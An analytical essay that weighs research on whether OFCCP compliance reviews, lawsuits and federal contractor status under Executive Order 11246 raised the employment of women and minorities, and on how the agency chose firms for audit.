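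The effects of the early reviews also lasted. Kalev and Dobbin estimated that a 1970s review raised white women's odds by 29% in the 1970s, 33% in the 1980s and 37% in the 1990s. For Black men, the increases were 25%, 26% and 24%. For Black women, the effect grew from a non-significant 11% in the 1970s to 30% in the 1990s. A first review in the 1980s raised white women's odds by 13% and Black men's by 6% in that decade, but neither effect was significant in the 1990s.

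Lawsuits had smaller effects. The typical establishment that faced any lawsuits faced six. If the first came in the 1980s, the coefficients imply that six lawsuits raised white women's odds by about 20%, Black women's by 10% and Black men's by 7%. Kalev and Dobbin conclude that lawsuits, unlike reviews, worked about as well after 1980 as before. That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because most of the effect comes from the number of lawsuits, and the model assumes that each additional lawsuit has the same effect in every decade. The model does allow the effect of the first lawsuit to vary by decade. That effect was close to zero for suits from the 1970s, but for suits from the 1980s it was positive for white women and negative for Black men.

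The results for the 1970s reviews also come from few workplaces. Establishments first reviewed in that decade supply about 830 yearly records, or 4.5% of the total. With twenty-odd records each, that is about 40 establishments. The records start in 1971, so a workplace reviewed in 1975 has at most four years of earlier data for checking whether its management was already changing. Kalev and Dobbin checked for changes that began before the first lawsuit, but they don't describe the same check for reviews.

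The figures for Black managers are less certain than those for white women. In 55% of the yearly records, the establishment had no Black men in management, and in 71% it had no Black women. The log odds of a zero share are undefined, so the researchers replaced zero managers with half a manager. They tried other substitutes and got similar results.

### Did reviews change how firms hired?

Kalev and Dobbin think that the early reviews had lasting effects because they changed firms' routines, the procedures staff follow by habit. An officer in the 1970s might find that a firm filled supervisors' jobs by asking current supervisors for names, and press the firm to post the openings. Once posting was routine, staff would keep doing it after the officer had left, and probably after everyone had forgotten why it began. A quick check of the firm's papers would be much less likely to reveal how the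 firm was filling those jobs.

On this view, a lawsuit mainly gives a firm a reason to avoid the next lawsuit. Kalev and Dobbin cite research by Wooten and James on employers that faced repeated suits. Many of these employers changed little because they defended their practices or treated the case as an isolated event.

The best evidence for the routines hypothesis is that the early gains lasted after 1981, when sanctions became rarer. At the workplaces reviewed in the 1970s, the gains held for twenty years. If firms had promoted women and Black men only because they feared OFCCP, they should have relaxed their efforts. Kalev and Dobbin also cite a survey by Konrad and Linnehan, who found that employers that had been reviewed were more likely to take active steps to recruit women and minorities.

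But Kalev and Dobbin never tested whether reviews changed routines, and their model makes the hypothesis harder to assess because it controls for written hiring and promotion rules, internal job postings, grievance procedures and diversity programmes. If reviews worked by leading firms to adopt these practices, the effect would appear in the estimates for the practices, not for the reviews. The large effects in the table exclude any such effect, so they must come from routines that the survey didn't record or from something other than routines. Formal personnel policies, the most obvious kind of routine, had no positive effect on any of the three groups.

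The effects may have lasted because the people promoted early on stayed, even if the firms went back to old methods. A woman who became a manager in 1978 could still have been one in 1998, and she may have hired or trained other women in the meantime. The researchers controlled for the make-up of top management and of the rest of the workforce, which should account for some of this but not all of it.

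The lasting gains also seem to conflict with Leonard's finding that contractors fell back after 1980, but both could be true. Leonard counted all Black employees at all contractors, most of which had never been reviewed, while Kalev and Dobbin's result is about managers at workplaces that had been reviewed. Contractors that had acted only because they might be reviewed could have fallen back, while those that had been through a thorough review kept their gains. No one has tested this directly.

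### Other explanations

Penalties were heavier before 1981, which may be why firms took reviews more seriously then. Kalev and Dobbin cite a survey in which Edwards found that the severity of punishment did more than the chance of detection to make managers comply. But they argue that if penalties had driven the results, reviews and lawsuits would have shown similar patterns. That argument isn't convincing, because losing federal contracts is a different threat from paying damages.

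Penalties were rare even in the 1970s. By Leonard's count, the government had debarred fewer than 30 firms in the programme's history, and officials issued show-cause notices in only 1% to 4% of reviews. The back pay that OFCCP won in 1980 came to about $2,100 a person and went to fewer than 1 in 150 of the women and minority workers at the reviewed establishments.

Leonard had also found that, at establishments officials reviewed more than once during the 1970s, conciliation agreements, progress reports and show-cause notices made no clear difference to the workforce a year later. He warned that officials may have saved these measures for the most resistant firms, which would hide any effect. Still, it's hard to see how so few penalties could explain most of the difference between the decades, unless firms greatly overestimated the risk of being penalized.

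OFCCP also asked less of contractors after 1980. The Clinton White House's *The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs* summarises a 1995 report by the Equal Employment Advisory Council, an association of 300 contractors. According to the council, OFCCP in the 1970s generally had firms set hiring rates above availability and could impose "catch-up goals" on those that fell short. The council said these goals had worked as quotas and the agency abandoned them in the early 1980s. The White House review concluded that the available evidence did not support claims of widespread quotas.

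If the council is right, some of the early gains may have come from preferences that the rules prohibited. That would help explain why contractors fell back once the pressure eased. It does less to explain why the workplaces reviewed in the 1970s kept their gains.

Perhaps the early gains were easier to make. In 1971 many firms had practices that any reviewer would have noticed, and by 1985 lawsuits and changing attitudes had removed many of them. The year effects in Kalev and Dobbin's model adjust for the general rise in women and Black managers, but not for the decline in how much a review could still correct. OFCCP also did many more first-time reviews in the 1980s, so the firms it reviewed then may have differed from the ones it had chosen earlier.

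This explanation seems incomplete, though. It implies that other firms should have made the same easy changes later and caught up, but the workplaces reviewed in the 1970s were still ahead in the 1990s, and for white women the estimated lead had grown slightly.

The 1990s offer a partial test of these explanations because the Clinton administration revived some of the penalties and debarred seven contractors in three years. First reviews in that period still had no significant effect. OFCCP completed about 4,000 reviews in fiscal 1994, according to GAO. GAO's *Equal Employment Opportunity* also reports that OFCCP's staff had shrunk by a further 15% since 1989. Because reviews remained ineffective after some penalties returned but staffing did not, the evidence favours shallow reviews over light penalties as the explanation. However, we would also expect this result if the easy gains had run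 out.

The remaining doubt is whether the survey dated early reviews accurately. The managers who answered it in 2002 had worked at their establishments for 11 years on average, so most had not been there for a review in the 1970s. They relied on records and colleagues, and 18% of those who reported a review couldn't date the first one. The researchers estimated the missing dates. When they left those establishments out, the results became slightly stronger.

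That check deals with wrong dates but not with forgotten reviews. A review that led to new procedures or a long dispute would probably leave a trace in the files, while one that ended with a routine letter might not. The 1970s group would then contain mostly reviews that had mattered, whereas managers in 2002 would remember recent reviews whether they had mattered or not. This could make early reviews look more effective than later ones even if they weren't. Kalev and Dobbin had no government list of reviews for either decade. Leonard's work on the 1970s used one, which avoids the problem, and he also found that reviews helped Black men, both in total employment and in moving into management.

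## Did the programme still change hiring after 2000?

After 2000, the programme probably changed hiring very little. For earlier decades, *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) found that the Black share of a workplace's employees rose once the firm became a federal contractor, and kept rising after the firm stopped being one. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor, 2022) applied a similar method to records from 2001 to 2014. It found no measurable gain when a workplace became a contractor, when it had to write an affirmative action plan, or when OFCCP audited it. The paper attributes this to poor compliance, but other explanations also fit the results.

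### Gains that outlasted the contract

Miller used EEO-1 reports from 1978 to 2004 in an event study, which lined workplaces up by their first year as a contractor and followed them for several years before and after. The earlier years show whether a trend was already under way before a workplace became a contractor, a check that the 1970s studies mostly lacked.

Miller concentrated on 36,030 establishments that became contractors and later left contracting for good, and compared them with 161,703 that were never contractors. Before the first contract, the Black share of employees followed the same trend in both groups. It then began to rise by about 0.18 percentage points a year at the new contractors, and after five years it was 0.88 points higher than the trend at the never-contractors implied. The new contractors had an average of 170 employees, of whom 13.5% were Black, so the gain amounts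 to one or two extra Black workers per establishment. Other versions of the analysis put the increase at between 0.13 and 0.19 points a year. Miller found similar results for Hispanic workers but almost no effect on women's employment.

He then lined up the same establishments by the year they left contracting. Their Black share was rising by about 0.32 points a year just before they left and by about 0.17 afterwards. Leaving therefore seems to have halved the growth without stopping it, and the share rose by another 0.8 points in the next five years. Many of these firms had been under the order only briefly. Only about 35% of the establishments were still contractors a year after their first year as contractors.

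If gains persist like this, a comparison of contractors with non-contractors will understate them, because some of the non-contractors are former contractors. Suppose a firm's workforce is 13% Black before its contract, 13.4% during it and 14% afterwards, with equally long periods before and after. Its average without a contract is 13.5%, so a researcher who compares years with and without a contract will conclude that the contract lowered the Black share by 0.1 percentage points. Miller thinks this is why Kurtulus found a combined gain for Black men and women of less than 0.1 points. Leonard had reported that the effect vanished in the 1980s. Miller found no sign of this, and suggests that their different methods may explain the disagreement.

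### Why would firms keep going?

Miller found little evidence that the Black share of employees kept rising because former contractors wanted to be ready for their next contract. After four years without a contract, a former contractor had about an 8% chance of holding one the next year, roughly the same as a firm that had never held one, yet its Black share was still rising. The share rose just as fast at establishments that never won another contract as at those that eventually did.

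The Black share of workers rose by similar amounts at the 43% of establishments that grew, so shrinking workforces probably don't explain the increase. Establishments tended to shrink once their contracts ended, which could have raised the Black share if other workers left while the number of Black workers stayed flat.

Miller's preferred explanation is that the order led firms to invest in "screening capital", meaning better ways of finding and judging applicants, such as job tests, trained personnel staff and links with schools. In his model, an employer who knows little about an applicant judges them by the average for their group.

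For example, suppose Black and white applicants both average 50 on some scale of productivity, and an employer hires anyone it expects to reach 60. It finds workers through its mostly white staff, so it puts 80% weight on what it hears about a white applicant but 40% on what it hears about a Black one, and the rest on the average of 50. A white applicant and a Black applicant each look like a 70. The employer expects 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66 from the white applicant and 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 50 = 58 from the Black applicant, so it hires only the white one.

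Now the firm adds a skills test that is equally informative about everyone. The weights rise to about 86% and 73%. If both applicants still look like a 70, the firm expects about 67 and 65, and hires both. A firm that has paid to develop such a test has little reason to drop it when the firm's contract ends.

Miller cites a survey by the economists Holzer and Neumark, who found that firms practising affirmative action used more screening methods than comparable firms. Larger workplaces also screen more, and Miller found that they had a higher Black share of employees than smaller ones when the person in charge of hiring was white, but a lower share when that person was Black. The model predicts this because better screening should help whichever group the employer understands less well. But the sample included fewer than 200 workplaces where a Black manager did the hiring, and large workplaces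 differ from small ones in many other ways.

Miller calls this evidence suggestive and says he can't rule out other mechanisms, such as new Black employees telling friends about vacancies or managers dropping stereotypes after working with Black colleagues. He also had data only on the make-up of the whole workforce, not on hires.

### New records for 2001 to 2014

Amano-Patiño and colleagues did have data on hires. The Census Bureau gave them access to payroll records covering about 96% of private-sector jobs in 18 states and the District of Columbia. The records did not cover California, Texas, New York or Florida. The researchers linked them to the government's public list of contracts and their values, and to OFCCP audit records obtained through a freedom-of-information request.

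The three sources have no common identifier, so the researchers matched workplaces by name and address. This method inevitably misses some contractors, which then look like non-contractors. The researchers therefore compared new contractors with workplaces that would win their first contract later, rather than with apparent non-contractors.

They also tested the effect of the written plan separately. Winning a contract can change a firm's hiring for reasons unrelated to the order. They cite research on construction firms that took on 8% more employees after winning federal work. So they compared contractors that had reached the $50,000 threshold, and therefore had to write a plan, with contractors that had always stayed below it. This test and the audit test covered only firms with at least 50 employees.

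The table shows the results for all minority workers combined.

| Event | Comparison group | Minority share before | Highest yearly estimate | Upper end of its 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contract | Workplaces that won a first contract later | 18.3% | +0.30 points, in year 4 | +0.653 points |
| First contract of $50,000 or more | Contractors always below $50,000 | 21.2% | +0.05 points, in year 2 | +0.324 points |
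| OFCCP audit | Contractors without an audit | 27.1% | +0.13 points, in the year of the audit | +0.404 points |

The figures in the last column are percentage points, although the 2022 draft describes them as percentage increases. After a first contract, for example, the highest estimate is 0.30 points with a standard error of 0.18, so the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 0.30 + 1.96 × 0.18 = 0.653 points. An increase of that size would raise the minority share from 18.3% to just under 19%.

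Each of these figures is the upper end of the interval for the year with the highest estimate. Some other years had lower estimates but wider intervals, which reach slightly higher. The highest upper limits are 0.78 points for a first contract in year five, 0.41 points for the plan in year three, and 0.52 points for an audit in year one. At a workplace with 200 employees, each of these limits amounts to less than two people.

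The researchers found little change in hiring either. The clearest hint of a gain was in the fourth year after a first contract, when the Black share of new hires was 0.41 percentage points higher, but this result was only borderline statistically significant. They also found no significant effect on pay.

A narrower test of the plan compared about 2,600 establishments whose first contracts were worth between $25,000 and $75,000. It found no significant effect on the Black share of workers or new hires, or on the pay gap, though Census confidentiality rules allowed only the direction and significance of these results to be published. But over 70% of the establishments on each side of the threshold had stopped contracting within five years, so many had little time to act on a plan.

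Firms don't seem to have tried to avoid the plan requirement. The researchers found a cluster of contracts at exactly $50,000, whereas firms trying to avoid the burden of writing a plan would have stayed just under that amount. They suggest that firms either found compliance cheap or didn't know about the rule. OFCCP itself estimated that a first plan takes 108 hours, so ignorance seems at least as likely. The researchers also cite a GAO report in which 20 of 24 contractors relied on outside advisers to work out which rules applied to them.

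### How different are the two results?

Amano-Patiño and colleagues estimate that a first contract raised the Black share of a firm's workforce by 0.07 percentage points after five years, with an upper limit of 0.34. Miller's estimate is much higher, at 0.88, but the Black share before the first contract was also higher in his sample, at 13.5% compared with 5.6%. If the effect is proportional to the starting share, his estimate would be equivalent to about 0.37 points in the newer sample, just above the upper limit. The newer sample also includes small firms that never had to write a plan.

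The plan test's results conflict more clearly with Miller's. At workplaces that crossed the $50,000 threshold, the Black share started at 8.6%, so a gain proportional to his would be about 0.56 percentage points. The estimate after five years was −0.20, with an upper limit of 0.13. The comparison is still imperfect because contractors below the threshold also had to follow the order's basic rules against discrimination, so the test would miss any effect those rules had on both groups.

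The best evidence that something changed over time is a replication. In slides from August 2023, Amano-Patiño and colleagues applied Miller's method to the same kind of EEO-1 reports he had used. They found a smaller effect for 1990 to 2004 than he had found for 1978 to 2004, and no effect for 2001 to 2014. The new payroll data and the choice of states therefore can't account for the whole difference.

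### What happened after an audit

For the audit test, the researchers followed workplaces for up to five years after OFCCP audited them. The Black share of their workforce changed by between −0.39 and +0.10 percentage points relative to contractors that had no audit, depending on the year, and none of these estimates was statistically significant. The estimates for Hispanic workers, women and minority workers as a whole were not significant either.

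In the 1983 draft of his study, Leonard estimated that a review in the 1970s added about 1 percentage point to Black men's share of the workforce and 0.7 points to Black women's. In the newer data, the upper limit on an audit's effect after five years was about 0.3 points for Black men and women together. If the comparison is sound, audits after 2000 were much less effective than the early reviews appeared to be.

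Four years after an audit, the minority share of new hires was 2.9 percentage points lower than expected from the comparison, and after five years it was 2.4 points lower. Both results are statistically significant, but the draft doesn't discuss them. They are two of 24 estimates for the years from the audit onwards, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in a set that large. They don't show that audits reduced minority hiring, but they don't suggest a gain either.

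The draft's abstract calls the audits "randomized", which overstates the design. Citing the GAO report, the researchers assumed that firms couldn't predict an audit, but no experimenter decided which firms to audit. The draft also says that OFCCP usually aimed its audits at larger contractors, so a firm might be chosen for its size and still not expect the audit. Audited and unaudited workplaces had similar trends before the audits, which supports the comparison but can't prove that it is fair.

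The estimates are also averages over all audits, whatever the officers found. If one audit in five uncovered a real barrier and raised the minority share by 1 point, while the other four changed nothing, the average effect would be 0.2 points, well within the intervals. So the results are evidence against a large average effect, but they don't rule out occasional useful audits.

In the abstract of their May 2025 revision, Amano-Patiño and colleagues report a "disconnect" at audited establishments between complying with the law as written and making changes that affect the workforce. In 2022 they had instead blamed a "lack of compliance". More audits might have helped if firms were ignoring the rules, but if firms were already doing what the rules literally required, more audits of the same kind would mostly have confirmed it. The 2022 estimates show only that workforces didn't measurably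 change after an audit, which is consistent with either explanation.

### Why did the effect disappear?

The researchers' main explanation in 2022 was weak enforcement. OFCCP lost 28% of its staff between 2001 and 2010, yet by Miller's count it averaged 4,500 reviews a year, slightly more than in 1994. As in the 1980s, fewer officers were doing at least as many reviews. Miller also found larger gains at firms with several establishments, which were more likely to be audited, but these firms differ from single-site firms in other ways too.

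But weak enforcement doesn't easily explain why Miller's effect existed. Many of the firms he studied became contractors in the 1980s and 1990s, when reviews were already shallow and penalties rare. The replication also found a smaller effect for 1990 to 2004, which suggests that the decline began before the staff cuts of the 2000s, though that period runs a few years into the 2000s.

Firms may instead have had little left to correct, and we wouldn't expect a contractor with no shortfall to change. To test this, the researchers repeated their analysis on firms that did have a shortfall and again found no effect. They take this as evidence that these firms weren't doing what the rules still required of them.

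This test is weaker than it sounds because it probably included many firms that had no shortfall by OFCCP's standards. The payroll records don't give occupations, so the researchers sorted workers into 20 categories by age and education. They counted a firm as falling short if a group was below 80% of its availability in even one category. A workplace with 100 employees has an average of five people in each category. If Black workers are 6% of the available pool, we'd expect an average of 0.3 Black workers per category, so almost any workplace of that size will have categories with none.

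According to the 2025 abstract, firms entering the programme were "positively selected", which presumably means they already employed more workers from the protected groups than other firms did. The abstract adds that the order still had room to make a difference. In Miller's data, future contractors had almost the same share of Black workers as firms that never became contractors. If that changed after 2000, part of the effect may have disappeared because the firms that won contracts had less catching up to do.

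Some firms may also have made their gains before the study began. The contract records start in 2001, so a firm that appears to win its first contract in 2003 could have held others in the 1990s. If Miller is right about persistence, that firm had already changed, and another contract might add little. Former contractors in the comparison group might also have still been improving. Both problems would push the estimates towards zero. The test of contracts between $25,000 and $75,000 reduces these problems by requiring four earlier years without a contract. It also showed no effect, but it was a small test.

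The researchers could also have missed an effect because they identified contractors from the names and addresses in contract records. A contract held by one part of a company brought all its establishments under the order, so a branch may have been following a plan for years before its own address appeared in those records. The researchers would then have dated its first contract too late.

None of these explanations accounts for everything. The replication with EEO-1 reports makes it unlikely that the missing effect comes only from the new data. It is much less clear whether contractors had stopped responding to the rules or had already adopted the practices the rules once pushed them towards.

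### Random audits, and hiring since 2025

OFCCP selected some establishments for audit at random, which allows a better test of audits' effects. Arnold Ventures' *Effects of Federal antidiscrimination and affirmative action enforcement audits* describes a project the foundation funded from 2019 to 2021. Kurtulus and the sociologist Donald Tomaskovic-Devey planned to study about 111,000 establishments eligible for a randomised audit in 2012. They would compare the share of women and minorities in the whole workforce and in management, over the next four years, at the establishments OFCCP chose and those it didn't.

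With random selection, the two groups should differ only by chance, so the researchers wouldn't need to assume that firms couldn't predict the audits. They also wrote their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards. Arnold Ventures describes the design but gives no findings.

The evidence since the order's revocation in January 2025 mostly concerns programmes, not hiring. Crowell & Moring's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework*, a law firm alert, reports that most contractors had dropped their affirmative action programmes under the order before the 2026 rule formally ended the requirement. Catalyst's *Most US companies remain committed to fair and inclusive workplaces* (2026), a survey conducted with New York University's law school, found that 51% of federal contractors said they were scaling back inclusion efforts,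 while 52% of other companies said they were increasing them. A firm can change either its programme or its hiring without changing the other.

*What Happens to Contractors After States Ban Affirmative Action?* (2026) measures employment directly, but under a different policy. After states stopped using affirmative action in awarding their own contracts, contractors owned by women and minorities gradually cut staff, and Black-owned businesses cut the most. Those bans affected which owners got help winning state work, while Executive Order 11246 concerned whom contractors hired, regardless of who owned the firm.

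Even good hiring data from 2025 and 2026 might not settle the question. Contractors would keep many of their gains for years after the rules ended if Miller is right, and would have few recent gains to lose if the order had stopped working by 2001. Both accounts predict little immediate change. A sudden fall in minority hiring at contractors would be more surprising but also hard to interpret, because the government withdrew the old requirements from every contractor at once and later added new ones.

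## How were firms chosen for audit, and did the choice find violators?

OFCCP never found a reliable way to choose firms that were discriminating. In the 1970s, reviewers mostly went to large workplaces, many of which already employed more women and minorities than average. By the 1990s the agency had a statistical screen based on EEO-1 reports, and from 2018 it published its selection rules, which mainly favoured large establishments. About 2% of its audits between 2010 and 2015 found discrimination. Either few contractors were discriminating or the audits missed most of those that were, and we can't tell which from the finding rate alone.

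### Officers' discretion in the 1970s

In the 1970s, the government had formal systems for picking workplaces with few women or minority workers compared with others in the same area and industry, but officials said in interviews that nobody really used them (Leonard 1984, *Affirmative Action as Earnings Redistribution*). Compliance officers told Leonard they reviewed firms that were large or growing. One officer, tired of being asked about his method, said he had a summer place by the beach and so reviewed oceanside establishments in the summer.

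To see which establishments were reviewed, Leonard matched records of reviews from 1975 to 1979 with data on the 1974 workforces of 7,968 contractor establishments, all in industries that the Defense Department oversaw. Of these establishments, 23% had been reviewed.

| Establishment in 1974 | Share reviewed, 1975 to 1979 |
|---|---|
| No Black men | 11% |
| 10% to 20% Black men | 30% |
| No women | 0% |
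| 35% to 40% women | 30% |
| 50 employees or fewer | 3% |
| 750 to 1,000 employees | 45% |
| More than 8,000 employees | 31% |

These raw figures can mislead, because a small plant in an area with few Black residents is unlikely both to employ Black men and to be reviewed. Leonard therefore controlled for size, region, industry and type of workforce. The odds of a review were still about 60% lower at establishments with no minority men than at those where minority men were over 15% of the workforce. The odds were about 40% lower where women held 1% to 10% of the jobs than where women held more than half.

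He then repeated the analysis within the six largest cities, which better accounts for local differences in population. Establishments with no minority men were now about as likely to be reviewed as those with many. Establishments with no women were still much less likely to be reviewed, but there were only about ten of them. The evidence that reviewers avoided the least diverse workplaces is therefore weak, though there is still no sign that they sought them out.

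Leonard tried to work out what goal this pattern would serve. An agency looking for discrimination should start with the firms that have the lowest shares of women or minorities, and it should be stricter with larger firms, where a low share is less likely to be due to chance. If 10% of the available workers are Black, a workforce that is 7% Black is unremarkable at a firm of 100 people but suspicious at a firm of 2,500.

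An agency that instead wanted political support for raising the earnings of women and minorities would concentrate on skilled jobs, where qualified people are scarce and employers have to raise pay to attract them. Leonard found that reviewers favoured workplaces with many professionals and managers. He concluded that the programme was better understood as redistributing jobs and earnings than as attacking the most blatant discrimination.

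That inference about purpose is much less certain than the finding about who was reviewed. Leonard offers a more mundane explanation: supervisors judged officers by how many reviews they completed. Large firms with tidy records and a personnel department were the quickest to review, and such firms also tend to employ many professionals. His data were also incomplete. For 1976 he had records of about 4,300 of the 10,647 reviews, and he couldn't match half of those records to a workforce report.

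### Screening by headcount

By 1995, OFCCP's policy was to choose about 84% of its reviews outside construction from a list of establishments that a computer had flagged. District directors picked another 15% themselves, for instance after complaints or a large new contract, and 1% were chosen at random.

The screen, as GAO described it in 1995, compared an establishment's percentage of women in each of the nine EEO-1 job categories with the average for federal contractors in the same industry and area. It averaged the nine results, then did the same for minorities. It flagged an establishment if either average was below 80% of the norm and women or minorities were also concentrated in the lower-paid jobs.

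Averaging could hide a serious gap. A firm that matched the norm for women in eight of the nine categories but had no women managers would average 8 ÷ 9, or 89%, and pass the screen.

GAO objected to the screen because it pooled all minority groups. A firm whose workforce was 30% Hispanic and had no Black employees would look normal in an area where contractors averaged 15% Hispanic and 15% Black employees. OFCCP replied that it had to pool the groups to have enough people for a valid statistical comparison. Small workplaces do pose this problem, but officials conceded that some areas had large enough minority populations to analyse each group separately, and the Labor Department agreed to test that approach.

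The random draw was far too small to show whether flagged firms were more likely to discriminate than the rest. OFCCP completed 4,179 reviews in fiscal 1994, and 1% of that is about 42. If 3% of contractors were discriminating, a sample that size would contain one or two of them.

### A survey that doubled the odds

In 2000 OFCCP introduced the Equal Opportunity Survey, which asked contractors about hiring, pay and length of service, partly to identify the firms most likely to be breaking the rules. The agency abolished the survey six years later, largely because of a study by the consulting firm Abt Associates. OFCCP's *Affirmative Action and Nondiscrimination Obligations of Contractors* (2006) describes the study.

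Abt drew a random sample of about 10,000 establishments, stratified by region, industry and size, for OFCCP to survey. It selected 6,400 of them for review. Of these, 1,888 had both a completed review and usable survey answers. Reviewers had found systemic discrimination, meaning a pattern or practice that affects many people, at 63 of the 1,888, or 3.3%. Abt then built a model to predict from the survey answers which establishments had such a finding.

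| How 1,888 establishments are screened | Number audited | Discriminators found | Share of audits that find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 637 | About 21 | 3.3% |
| By the model, with a low threshold | 637 | 42 | 6.6% |
| By the model, with a high threshold | 143 | 16 | 11.2% |

At the low threshold, the model flagged twice as many discriminators as a random draw of the same size would have included. OFCCP reported that this was only slightly better than chance and emphasised that 93% of the flagged establishments were false positives. But when only 3.3% of establishments have the problem, almost any screen will be wrong about most of those it flags. To be right about half of them, it would have to do 15 times better than chance.

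Abt appears to have tested the model on the same establishments it used to build it, so the model might not have done as well on new firms. The model also missed a third of the known discriminators at the low threshold and three quarters at the high one. Still, a screen that might double the yield of audits seems worth improving. OFCCP also had to weigh the burden on the contractors that filled in the survey, and many employers said the survey was useless to them.

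Supporters of the survey argued that the study's sample was skewed. The National Women's Law Center pointed out that it left out firms that had refused to answer, denied that OFCCP had jurisdiction or sent in inconsistent figures. OFCCP replied that the 673 establishments that never responded could hardly matter, because Abt had drawn the sample at random. That reasoning is mistaken, because a random draw doesn't make establishments that ignore a survey similar to those that answer it. If 10% of the 673 were discriminating, that would be 67 cases, more than the study found. OFCCP's reply about inconsistent figures was stronger, since Abt reran the analysis with looser standards and got much the same model.

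### Why selection became "neutral"

OFCCP could not audit a firm on suspicion alone, because the Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court applied that rule to inspections of businesses in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a workplace safety case. According to GAO's 2016 summary of the law, an agency can choose a contractor based on specific evidence of a violation, reasonable standards set in advance, or an administrative plan with neutral criteria. These limits are meant to stop officials from using inspections to harass particular firms.

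The rule could hamper the agency. In a 2018 case, a federal district court held that OFCCP had violated the Fourth Amendment by moving up a construction contractor's review after hearing informal verbal complaints of discrimination. OFCCP then said it would no longer move up scheduled reviews because of complaints, but would investigate signed, written complaints separately.

OFCCP officials told GAO that "neutral" selection does not have to be random. An agency can apply the same rule to every contractor, such as going in alphabetical order or starting with the largest. It can also select by risk. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OFCCP Did Not Show It Adequately Enforced EEO Requirements* (2020) notes that OFCCP could have targeted particular industries, regions or employment practices, as long as its plan drew on neutral sources. The Fourth Amendment therefore explains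 why officers couldn't choose firms on a hunch, but it doesn't explain why OFCCP had no working measure of risk.

In 2018 OFCCP began publishing its selection rules, which an employers' group called "unprecedented", according to *OFCCP Explains Process for Determining Which Organizations Are Scheduled* (2018). The agency's *Methodology for Developing the Supplement to the FY 2018 Supply & Service Scheduling List* (2018) sets out the steps for a list of 750 establishments:

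1. Remove establishments whose contracts were about to expire.
2. Give each district office a share of the list in proportion to its staff.
3. Within each district, rank establishments from most employees to fewest.
4. Work down the ranking, taking no more than ten establishments from any parent company across this list and the one before it.
5. Put the chosen establishments in random order.

The only random step came at the end, after the agency had chosen the establishments, so it affected only when each one was reviewed. A lawyer writing in Constangy's *OFCCP released scheduling methodology for compliance evaluations* concluded that the agency had no way to identify likely violators, at least for that year's list.

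The selection criteria varied across later lists. To compile a list of 400 establishments in 2022, OFCCP again looked for gaps between a firm's EEO-1 figures and industry and local averages, according to Clements in *OFCCP Releases New Supply & Service Scheduling List of 400 Establishments*. The last list under the order, in November 2024, named 2,000 establishments, and OFCCP generally considered only those with at least 400 employees, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Smaller workplaces could therefore be almost certain that they would not be on that list, although OFCCP could still review an unlisted establishment, for example after a complaint.

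### What the government's own auditors found

GAO returned to the subject in 2016 and concluded that OFCCP had no reasonable assurance that it was auditing the riskiest contractors. The agency had reviewed 2,345 establishments in fiscal 2015, about 2% of those it oversaw. Since it hadn't picked them at random, it couldn't generalise from them to contractors as a whole, and it didn't know which characteristics went with violations. (The researchers in the Arnold Ventures project described the 2012 selection as randomised, so practice may have differed between lists.)

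OFCCP had tried to build a risk model, but officials said it didn't prove useful, partly because they had built it from past reviews of firms that were not chosen at random. If officers rarely review small warehouses, for example, such a model can't reliably predict violations there, even if they are common. The Department of Labor's *Using Administrative Data to Address Federal Contractor Violations* (2013) had looked for factors linked to violations in ten years of reviews, but poor data limited the reliability of its results.

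A contractor's chance of an audit also depended on its location. The number of compliance officers in a district office ranged from 1 to 26, mostly because staff had left at different rates, and OFCCP assigned each office reviews according to its staffing. OFCCP assigned reviews by location to save on travel, but GAO pointed out that by 2015 only a quarter of reviews involved a visit.

The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found similar problems in construction, where OFCCP had closed 1,013 reviews between October 2013 and March 2019. OFCCP said its strategy was to focus on the worst offenders, but it had never assessed which contractors those were. It chose 56% of the contractors by neutral criteria, such as contract size and dates, and recorded no reason for choosing the other 44%. It found systemic discrimination in 1% of its reviews of the first group and in none of its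 reviews of the second.

OFCCP blamed an outdated computer system and the lack of any complete list of construction contractors. The Inspector General replied that the agency could have learned from complaints, EEO-1 reports and its own closed cases. For example, 80% of the contractors with systemic discrimination had only one facility, and 90% were being reviewed for the first time. These percentages are weak evidence because they are based on only about ten cases (1% of 1,013), and because interpreting them requires knowing how many of the other contractors also had one facility or had never been reviewed.

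The Inspector General also criticised the hiring goals that officers used to assess construction contractors, which were still based on the 1970 census. By 2018, the minority share of the construction workforce had risen by 31.5 percentage points and women's share by 3.5 points. A contractor could therefore meet its goal while employing far fewer minority workers than its competitors. OFCCP hadn't updated the goals because it wanted to avoid a long and costly rulemaking. Better selection wouldn't have solved this problem, because officers could audit a violator and still not notice anything wrong.

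### What a 3% finding rate can mean

In the 2026 rule that ended the programme, OFCCP says it typically reviewed under 2% of contractors a year and issued discrimination findings in 3% of cases. The Labor Department cites these figures to argue that ending the reviews would not weaken protection against discrimination. Other figures are also low, but they depend heavily on the definition of a violation.

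| Reviews | Any violation | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 1994 | 74% | Not counted separately |
| Random sample for the Abt study | Not counted | 3.3%, systemic only |
| Fiscal 2010 to 2015, outside construction | 22% | 2% |
| Construction, 2013 to 2019, neutral selection | 57%, record-keeping or technical | 1%, systemic only |

The share of reviews that found a violation fell from 74% in 1994 to 17% in 2015. Some contractors probably did improve, but a change in how firms were selected, how deep the reviews went or what officers wrote down could on its own produce a fall like this. In 1994, most reviews were of firms that the screen had flagged, and most included a site visit. GAO also warned in 2016 that OFCCP couldn't count technical violations accurately.

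If officers never accuse an innocent firm, the finding rate is:

finding rate = share of audited firms that are violating × share of those violations that the audit detects

If audits find violations at 3% of firms, it could be that 3% of firms violate the rules and audits catch all of them, or that 30% do and audits catch one in ten. We can't tell from the rate alone how well the audits work or how badly they are needed.

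False accusations complicate this further, and contractors often disputed the agency's findings. If 2.1% of firms are violators, audits catch half of them, and officers wrongly accuse 2% of innocent firms, the finding rate is 0.021 × 0.5 + 0.979 × 0.02. That is again about 3%, but about two thirds of the findings are wrong.

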